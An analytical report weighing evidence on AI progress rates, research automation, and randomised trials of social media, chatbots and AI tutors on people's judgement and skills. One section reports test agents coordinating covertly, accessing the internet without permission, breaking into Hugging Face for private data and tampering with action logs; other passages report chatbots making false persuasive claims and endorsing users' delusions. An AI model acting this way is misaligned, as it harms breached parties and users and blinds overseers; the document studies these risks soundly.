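The best-known record of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes 50% of the time, which Tadepalli used to measure capability. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and security tasks, times them, and then fits a curve showing how an AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long an AI can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon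 of about two and a quarter hours. Of the tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated that the doubling time fell from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135 days in 2025. He had thought progress might accelerate much more because companies had greatly scaled up their training, but he saw no very large jumps.

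METR found that steady exponential growth fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. This is evidence against an explosion already under way then, but weak evidence about the future, because people still did nearly all AI research in those years.

The closest thing to a jump came in early 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. She had predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year and soon thought that far too low. By AI Impacts' method, though, this was a small discontinuity. Growth from five to 12 hours is 1.26 doublings, which would take nearly nine months at the long-run pace, so Opus 4.6 came about six months early. At the faster 2025 pace, it was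 only about three months early. It may not have been early at all, because the 95% confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

That interval is so wide because METR had too few long tasks. By May 2026 it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but AI did worse where the work called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

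Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, combines many benchmarks into one index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on this index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts. Ability started to grow faster, as happened in the 15 trends that AI Impacts found, but it did not leap on any one day.

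### Whether the scales can be trusted

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has a proper scale. One more point on a benchmark, or one more doubling of the time horizon, need not mean the same gain in ability each time, whereas one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat. If so, a chart may show a jump when progress was steady, or steady progress when ability jumped.

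METR's data provide direct evidence that steady improvement in AI can look like a jump. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. It found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take half an hour, but that beyond half an hour, difficulty rises steadily with length. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold gains. A model that improved steadily would appear to advance suddenly through the first range.

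The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length, and it matters more for choosing between the two models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

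AI companies also track pretraining loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text before it is trained to be an assistant. They had mostly kept these figures private, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's record in November 2026, and Anthropic's chief science officer published his company's in December. Loss has fallen over time at both companies. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes later in training and which Epoch AI connects with the acceleration of 2024. A model's ability to write code or do research could therefore improve a great deal while its loss stayed the same.

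### How much of the research AI does

According to Chan and colleagues, AI wrote a few percent of the code that Anthropic approved in January 2025 and over 80% by May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

The second figure is more important, because people can write code faster without doing research much faster. It also looks like a real jump. One possible explanation, suggested by the flight of 1919, is that AI systems got steadily more reliable until people no longer had to check each step, and that this happened for many tasks at once. The rise can't continue at this rate, since the share was already 26% and can't go above 100%.

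Even so, 26% is far from enough for an explosion. If people put all their time into the other 74% of the work and did it no faster than before, research overall could go only about 1.35 times as fast. The remaining tasks may also be the difficult ones. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 failed some research debugging tasks that experienced people at OpenAI could finish in hours or days. But they also cite tentative extrapolations in which, by mid-2028, AI can do research projects that take people months.

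METR has tried to measure the effect on progress directly. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been improving nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence. The 1.9 figure is higher than the 1.35 calculated above, possibly because AI also speeds up work that people still lead, or because something else contributed.

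Outsiders don't have enough evidence to settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Even people who had seen that evidence could interpret much of it in several ways. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much research AI does, how well people oversee it, and where computing power goes. A few years of such figures would test the abrupt model better than any historical analogy. If returns to research effort are above 1, progress should keep speeding up as the share of automated work approaches 100%.

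### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests on about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

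AI agents can therefore organise themselves against the wishes of the people in charge, without anyone telling them to. Before July 2026, it was reasonable to doubt this. The agents' only goal may have been to do well on the tests. If so, the case is more worrying in one respect. It fits MIRI's argument about instrumental goals, because even a minor goal would have given the agents reasons to gain access and cover their tracks.

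But breaking into a company to get private information falls far short of taking power, and the incident provides no evidence that the agents could have kept control of anything after people found out. A takeover would require keeping control, probably for months, while governments and companies tried to cut off the computers involved. The agents also belonged to one company and faced the same kind of test, so they had an obvious reason to cooperate. Systems from rival companies, with different instructions, might find it much harder to agree.

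The attempt to alter the records may matter most for future cases, because investigators need records to work out what agents were trying to do and how many took part. More capable agents might be better at altering them.

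## Controlled experiments: do media and AI weaken people's judgement?

Postman and Russell argued from examples and theory that media change the people who use them. Researchers can test parts of that claim with randomised trials, which assign a treatment at random, so a clear difference between the groups afterwards probably comes from the treatment. They often report results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ from one another. An effect of 0.1 SD would move an average person ahead of about 54% of their group, and an effect of 0.3 SD ahead of about 62%.

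### Changing or leaving social media

Academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran several large trials around the 2020 US election. In one, they replaced the feed selected by an algorithm with one that showed the newest posts first. This changed the political content people saw and made them less active on the platforms. But according to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), the change had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes.

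*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes another trial, in which researchers reduced how much 23,377 Facebook users saw from sources that shared their politics by about a third. The users saw less uncivil language and more content from the other side, but none of eight attitude measures changed detectably, including dislike of opponents and belief in false claims. Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies* lists a third trial, on reshared posts, which also found no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions.

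Researchers in the same project also recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users and paid 27% of them to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election. This group took less part in politics, and the drop was mainly in online activity. Those who left Facebook also seemed to know less about general news, though they may have believed less misinformation. They may have been slightly less likely to vote for Trump, but that result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

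*Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports a similar trial during the 2022 French presidential election and combines its results with those of earlier trials. These trials are modern versions of the experiment Winner proposed. On average, people who left Facebook missed some news, and their well-being rose by only 0.05 SD, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd.

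In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Li, Bond and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion without an experiment. They tracked Americans' browsing during the 2020 election and the pandemic and found no clear link between time spent on four large platforms and the ability to tell true claims from false ones.

### Three trials that did find changes

More recent trials, all including X (formerly Twitter), have found effects. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of 1,256 American users. After three days of ordinary use, a language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules, and for the next seven days the extension moved such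 posts down some users' feeds and added more of them to others'.

People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than a control group did. People who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare this to about three years of change in American politics, but this comparison makes the effect sound larger than it is, because the yearly change is under one degree. The 2.1-degree estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Seeing fewer hostile posts made people less angry while they were scrolling, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey. About three-quarters of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience.

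Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own algorithm in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned users to the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, the share who called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable rose from about 20% to 25%. Party loyalty and hostility to the other party did not measurably change.

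Switching the algorithm off had no such effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them in the chronological feed, which may explain why the 2020 trials found no effect. If so, the algorithm's influence lasts after people turn it off, and a trial that only turns it off will miss it. This matters for the gradual model, in which the danger depends on what people can undo. However, only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, and people who avoid an algorithm may react to it differently from others. The trial also did not follow the same people through switching it on and then off again.

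The longest of these trials suggests that such effects do not simply keep growing. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gave 9,386 people either their ordinary feeds or one of five alternatives, across three platforms, for six months around the 2024 US election. The alternatives lowered polarization by an average of 0.03 SD and had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. The comparison with Piccardi and colleagues is rough, because the two trials changed the feeds in different ways.

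These experiments give Russell's theory mixed support. Algorithms can change their users' opinions, and most users may not notice. But Russell also suggested that companies gain when users become more extreme, and Piccardi and colleagues found that adding hostile posts did not measurably change time on the site or reposting. In Stray and colleagues' trial, people spent slightly more time on X with the alternative feeds. The shift that Gauthier and colleagues measured is better described as influence for whoever controls the feed. A different algorithm might have moved people the other way, and neither result would show that they had become worse at thinking.

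### Persuasion by chatbot

Unlike a feed, a chatbot can answer objections. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after talking with an AI system that argued for one side. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with no persuasive conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start.

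The researchers questioned some participants again a month later and found that between 36% and 42% of the effect remained for one model, GPT-4o. If the same share of the average effect lasts, one conversation leaves a shift of between three and four points. That is a large shift for a nine-minute conversation, although most of the initial change has gone.

A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, but giving the model personal information about the participant never added more than one point. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence worked best, raising the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Storytelling and appeals to people's moral values were less effective, and some of these techniques did worse than just telling the model to be persuasive.

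This complicates the view that AI persuasion is a kind of subjection. The participants changed their minds when they received a lot of relevant information, which is roughly what people with good judgement ought to do. But much of the information was wrong, and they had little chance to check it. Across all the experiments, 81% of the AI's claims were mostly accurate. For a newer version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when it was instructed to use facts and 78% under other instructions.

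In the most persuasive conditions, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. That is six or seven false claims, compared with about one in an average conversation. The false claims do not seem to have made the AI more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make facts up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The inaccuracy probably arises because a system that makes as many claims as it can runs out of accurate ones.

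Davidson hoped that truthful AI advisers would warn people who were about to lose control. These results show that models can become less accurate when a developer trains them for something other than accuracy. Training one set of models to choose the replies that would change people's minds most made them 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The systems were instructed to persuade people rather than advise them, so the results don't refute Davidson.

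The models in these experiments are now old. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts. So a campaign that relied on people to argue its case in writing would be at a disadvantage against one that used AI, even if it hired the best debaters in the world. This is the sort of competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

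In both sets of experiments, however, participants had agreed to take part in a study. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to sit through a long, dense political argument with a machine. The AI also argued only one side. In an election, both parties could use equally good systems, and much of the effect might cancel out, unless one company or government controlled the system that everybody used.

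### Loneliness and emotional reliance

There is much less evidence about emotional reliance. The best-known trial is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers had 981 people use ChatGPT every day for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive and harmful use.

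The assigned versions made little consistent difference. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent at the end, whichever version they had. But the amount of use was not randomly assigned, and people may have used the chatbot more because they were already lonely. Earlier studies found that even brief use can reduce loneliness. Every participant had a chatbot, so the trial can't show how they would have felt without one.

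Harris and Raskin predicted that companies would compete for intimacy. A fair test of whether this harms people would have to vary how much they use AI. For example, researchers could pay half of a group of heavy users to stop for two months, as others did with Facebook. Until such trials have results, the link between heavy use and dependence is a reason for concern but not evidence that one causes the other.

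### Help now and worse results later

For skills, some trials show the pattern the gradual model predicts. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practising mathematics. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the main figures. Students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students who worked alone, then scored 17% worse on a test without it. A third group, whose version gave hints but not answers, solved 127% more practice problems correctly than the students who worked alone and did about as well as them on the test.

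Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports a series of trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI help improved people's results at first, but when they then had to work without it, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Liu suggests that people get used to immediate answers and lose patience with difficulty. This is closer to dependence than anything in the social media trials, because people did worse once they lost the help.

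But even these results don't show that people lost a skill for good. The participants did worse soon after using AI, and might recover with a few days of practice. The Turkish students mostly failed to learn something new, rather than forgetting something they once knew.

### Why the tutor trials disagree

Three trials from 2026 tested AI in ordinary teaching. *Teaching with Gemini*, by Google and Fab AI, describes a trial in Sierra Leone. *One Click Away*, by Oreopoulos and Low, covers middle schools in Tennessee, and *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, covers a large American university.

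| Place | Students | Length | AI help | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 pupils in 48 classes | 8 weeks | Google's Gemini in half of all maths lessons, led by a teacher | Test scores 0.26 SD higher |
| Tennessee | Pupils behind in maths at 18 schools | 2 school years | A tutor called Khanmigo, alongside practice on the Khan Academy website | Test scores 0.06 to 0.08 SD higher per year |
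| US university | 2,379 students with 30 instructors | 1 semester | An optional assistant based on GPT-4o | Course grades 0.29 SD lower, or 0.37 SD lower among sections of the same course |

The university result is the most alarming but also the least convincing. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those used it only once. If using it had caused the whole 0.29 SD fall in grades, those 15% would have lost about 1.9 SD each, enough to move an average student into the bottom 3% of the class.

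The assistant could have done harm in other ways, for example if instructors taught differently because of it. Recorded participation in online activities such as discussions and quizzes also fell sharply in the courses that had it. But with only 15 instructors in each group, a few strict markers could make a large difference. The overall result also did not reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

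The Sierra Leone trial is better evidence, because an outside organisation wrote and ran the tests. Pupils worked in pairs on lessons that their teachers had prepared, and Gemini gave a direct solution in only 2% of its messages. The gain would move an average pupil ahead of about 60% of the others, though the 95% confidence interval runs from almost nothing to nearly 0.5 standard deviations. Stronger pupils gained more. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so the same software might help less elsewhere.

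In Tennessee, the AI tutor, Khanmigo, may have contributed nothing. Pupils gained about as much as other studies would predict from Khan Academy practice without AI. Khanmigo would not give them the answers, and they mostly ignored it. The typical pupil asked it for help in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake.

Other trials are more favourable to AI. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and scores rose by 0.32 SD, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, found a gain of 0.23 SD among 334 university students preparing for an exam. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor before a graduate-school entrance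 test, and the AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains. But in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, a trial with more than 6,000 middle-school students, only one form of AI help had produced even marginal gains a week later.

People can clearly use AI without being weakened by it. It seems to weaken them when it does their work for them, and to be harmless or useful when it makes them do the work themselves. This explanation fits most of the trials, although nobody designed them as a single comparison.

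For the gradual model, it matters which kind of help people choose when no teacher is watching. At the American university, 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students toward an answer. There is some evidence that a better product could change this. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a talking maths tutor in Arizona that half of 6,000 pupils used for at least two problems a week. Those pupils scored 0.11 SD higher than similar pupils, but the study did not assign use at random, so they may simply have been keener.

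### From individuals to whole societies

Most of these trials lasted a few weeks or less. In Piccardi and colleagues' trial, a week of extra hostile posts cooled people's feelings by 2.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. At that rate they would fall by about 130 degrees in a year, which is impossible, so the effect must slow down or stop. A one-week trial can't show whether it would settle at three degrees or thirty. The trials of learning have the same problem. A student who relies on AI for one exam may recover, but one who relies on it for twelve years of school may never develop the skills at all.

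A trial on individuals also leaves the society around them unchanged. Suppose researchers in 1985 had paid a thousand Americans to give up television for a year. The participants would still have voted for candidates the parties had picked partly for how they looked on television, and their friends would still have talked about what was on. The trial might have found no effect on their politics even if everything Postman wrote was true. A trial in which people leave Facebook for six weeks has much the same limitation.

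This does not always make the real effect larger than the measured one, because rival persuaders can cancel each other out and societies can develop the cultural antibodies that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Researchers could get closer to an answer by randomising whole schools or towns, so that friends and teachers changed together, but they can't randomise whole countries. Even the control groups now live among smartphones, algorithmic feeds and chatbots, so the trials compare a little more of a technology with a little less, while the older critics were comparing a society that had it with one that did not.

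Within those limits, the trials found that feeds and chatbots influence people, sometimes considerably in the case of chatbots, but they found nothing that amounts to "subjection". People could leave Facebook for six weeks without obvious harm, and neither feeds nor chatbots made them believe whatever they saw. Some of the results on skill do show "dependence", but only in the sense that people did worse without help they had just got used to.

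The gradual model requires stronger dependence, where people can't go back even when they want to. A student who fails a test without ChatGPT can still turn to a teacher who learned the material without it. None of these trials took AI away from a school where the teachers had also learned with it.

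## Observation: what people and institutions already hand to AI

Randomised trials need volunteers, and most end within weeks. Records of ordinary use cover far more people, and they include things no researcher could assign people to do, such as asking a chatbot whether to leave a marriage. But these records are much worse evidence of cause and effect.

### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

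The main study of this kind is *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026 by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and two other institutions. Two of its four authors also co-wrote the original paper on gradual disempowerment. This study looked at individual users instead of institutions.

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. Suppose someone has to decide whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince them the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure them, without their noticing, into putting economic needs above a forest they care about. Or, short of time, they might have the AI write their public comment and send it even though it doesn't express their view.

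This definition concerns what happens to people, not what they can do. Someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is not disempowered by this standard. The definition therefore leaves out the kind of loss that the US Naval Academy wanted to prevent, and a society could lose the ability to manage without AI and still not count as disempowered.

The researchers couldn't see users' real values or what users did after logging off, so they mostly measured disempowerment potential, or whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to one of the three distortions. They took about 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. One AI model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Other software grouped and summarised the results so nobody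 had to read private conversations.

The table shows how often severe potential occurred, using the rates in Anthropic's summary of the study. The last column applies those rates to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, a volume the researchers considered conservative.

| What is distorted | Example of a severe case | Frequency | Conversations per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 | about 76,000 |
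| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 | about 48,000 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | about 17,000 |

At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of one in a thousand would mean 100,000 conversations, so even a lower rate can affect a lot of people. But the number of people could be much smaller, because one user in a crisis could account for dozens of conversations. Other companies' chatbots may have quite different rates.

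About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis. That would be roughly 300,000 conversations a day. The AI did not necessarily cause this vulnerability, but disempowerment potential was more common among more vulnerable users. It was also moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

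The ratings are less precise than they look. In tests, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. Errors also matter more when cases are rare. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as a severe distortion of belief, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the cases in the first row.

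The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message the AI had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgements. Some users had sent AI-written messages to partners or relatives and then complained that "it wasn't me". Others had ended relationships because of conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. These rates are probably too low, since few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went wrong. However, nobody checked whether the users' accounts were true.

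In most of the worrying conversations, users asked what to do or whether they were right, and Claude gave them a definite answer instead of helping them think. It was not steering them towards a goal. False beliefs came mostly from Claude agreeing with what users already suspected, and rarely from facts it made up. This is closer to Postman's account, in which people's own tastes keep them in subjection, than to Russell's, in which an algorithm changes people to make them more predictable.

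### Approval and the trend over time

Users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted value judgements that weren't theirs. It stayed high when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they still believed it.

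In Oberman's model of an AI adviser, an answer that builds dependence lowers the AI's approval at first. These ratings show no such drop, so a company that trained its AI on immediate approval might encourage dependence even if the AI had no long-term strategy. The evidence is indirect because users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. The researchers also tested a preference model, software that predicts which answers people will like and is used to train AI. In 360 invented conversations designed to bring out the problem, using this model to choose answers did not much change how common disempowering ones were.

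The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, especially from around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The rise began at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued over several months, so the new models alone probably don't explain it.

The increase may partly reflect who leaves ratings. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and 400 are complaints about bad code. If the code improves and those complaints stop, the disempowering share rises from 2% to 3.3% without any change in how people use AI for advice. Users may also have become more willing to discuss their problems. A shift towards riskier subjects can't fully explain the increase, because the rates also rose within those subjects.

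The study covers one company's consumer product and treats each conversation separately, so it can't show whether someone who asked for help with one message in March needed it for every message by December. The gradual model is about this kind of growing dependence.

### AI wording in human speech

People also pick up language from AI. Hiromu Yakura and co-authors at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development analysed about 740,000 hours of academic talks on YouTube and podcast conversations. They identified words that ChatGPT uses more often than people do, such as "delve" and "meticulous", then found that people's spoken use of these words rose abruptly after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

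Some of the speakers may have been reading scripts that AI had helped to write. *Who's in Charge?* cites an analysis suggesting that members of the British House of Commons also use AI for their speeches, based on sudden changes in their language. Scripts are a less likely explanation for casual podcasts, where speakers probably absorbed the words from things they had read or heard. Some of them may never have used a chatbot.

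Saying "delve" is harmless, but the finding matters because it shows that AI output spreads from person to person, as the cultural part of Kulveit and colleagues' theory requires. It doesn't show that opinions spread in the same way. Adopting a word takes little effort and rarely conflicts with a person's beliefs, so words should spread much more easily than political views.

### Doctors with and without AI

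The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a common type of precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the change and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The review found no other direct evidence of lost skill among doctors.

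Between the two periods, the share of patients in whom doctors working without AI found a growth fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If lost skill caused the whole fall, then in six more patients out of every hundred, doctors missed a growth they would once have found. But the researchers didn't randomly choose which patients were examined without AI, and the patients themselves may have changed.

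A Norwegian trial then found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after they gave it up. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth at least 5 millimetres across:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
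|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no clear change from the first period to the last among the less experienced doctors. Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

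The Norwegian result is weaker than it looks, however. AI didn't help the experienced doctors find more growths, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The confidence interval for that group is also compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Every doctor in the Norwegian trial had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began. Neither study included doctors who had learned the procedure with AI from their first day, who would have no earlier skill to recover.

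### How much of the economy goes to workers

If institutions serve people because they need human work, a fall in labour's share of income could be an early warning. Kulveit and colleagues wrote that labour's share of US output had stayed close to 60% for over a century. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that employee compensation was 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. The US is on track for its first full year below half since records began in 1929.

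The two figures measure different things, so the difference between them does not mean that workers have lost ten percentage points. Gross domestic income is everything people and companies earn from production, and in theory it equals output. Employee compensation covers only employees' wages and benefits, while the 60% figure also includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work. Suppose a country earns $100. Employees get $50, and self-employed plumbers and shopkeepers make $10, of which $7 pays for their work and $3 is a return on their tools and premises. Employee compensation is then 50% of income, while labour's share is 57%.

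A third measure, which also counts the self-employed, covers only businesses outside farming, about 76% of the economy. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the labour share by this measure was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that it stayed between roughly 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century. So by any of these measures, the claim that labour's share is stable is out of date for American business.

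Most of the fall came before ChatGPT existed. GDN Online attributes it to weaker trade unions, factories moving abroad and, more recently, automation and possibly AI. Fortune (2026) reported a share of 53.8% for the third quarter of 2025, so the share fell by about 0.8 points over the following year. Even if AI caused all of that, it would explain no more than about a ninth of the drop from 60%. That 0.8-point fall is uncertain because the statistics agency has since revised its figures. An earlier figure for the second quarter of 2026 was 52.8%, lower than the "record low" of the next quarter.

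The share can also fall without employers needing fewer people. Over the year to the third quarter, hours worked rose slightly and hourly pay rose 1.0% after inflation, but output per hour rose 2.1%. Workers earned more, but profits grew faster. AI could contribute to the decline without replacing anybody, since a company that designs AI chips can make very large profits with relatively few employees. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in November 2026 that there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, though he saw signs that AI was replacing some younger, less experienced ones.

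These figures therefore give little support to the theory of gradual disempowerment, but they don't refute it either, because the share measures how much workers are paid, not how much others depend on them. Air traffic controllers earn a tiny fraction of national income, yet planes can't fly without them. If AI could do their job, they would lose most of their leverage long before the change appeared in national statistics.

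### When public bodies rely on automated advice

Governments used automated systems for important decisions well before chatbots, and investigations into several failures established what people did. In the Netherlands, the tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which childcare benefit claims to check for fraud, and foreign nationality could raise a parent's risk score. Officials reviewed the claims it selected, but Amnesty International found that the system didn't show them why a score was high. The authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of families for money, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The model caused only part of the harm, because politicians had written the rule that made parents repay everything for small mistakes, and the courts upheld it for years.

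In Michigan, a computer system accused people of unemployment fraud from 2013 to 2015. It followed fixed rules and was not AI in the modern sense, but the state's later review is useful because it separates cases by whether a person was involved. About 40,000 of the accusations involved no human judgement, and 85% of those were wrong. Officials played some part in about 23,000 others, of which 44% were wrong. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the officials' involvement may not explain the lower error rate. But an error rate of 44% shows that human involvement is little guarantee of accuracy.

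People overrule such systems at widely varying rates. From 2014, Poland used a computer system to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the system's choice but did so in fewer than 1% of cases. In Kentucky, a 2011 law required judges to consider a computed risk score before setting bail. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that judges often overrode the recommendation and, after an initial change, gradually returned towards their old habits. Judges have more status and independence than employment office staff, which may matter more than the quality of the software. Poland later dropped its system after a constitutional court ruling, even though staff had almost always accepted the system's choices.

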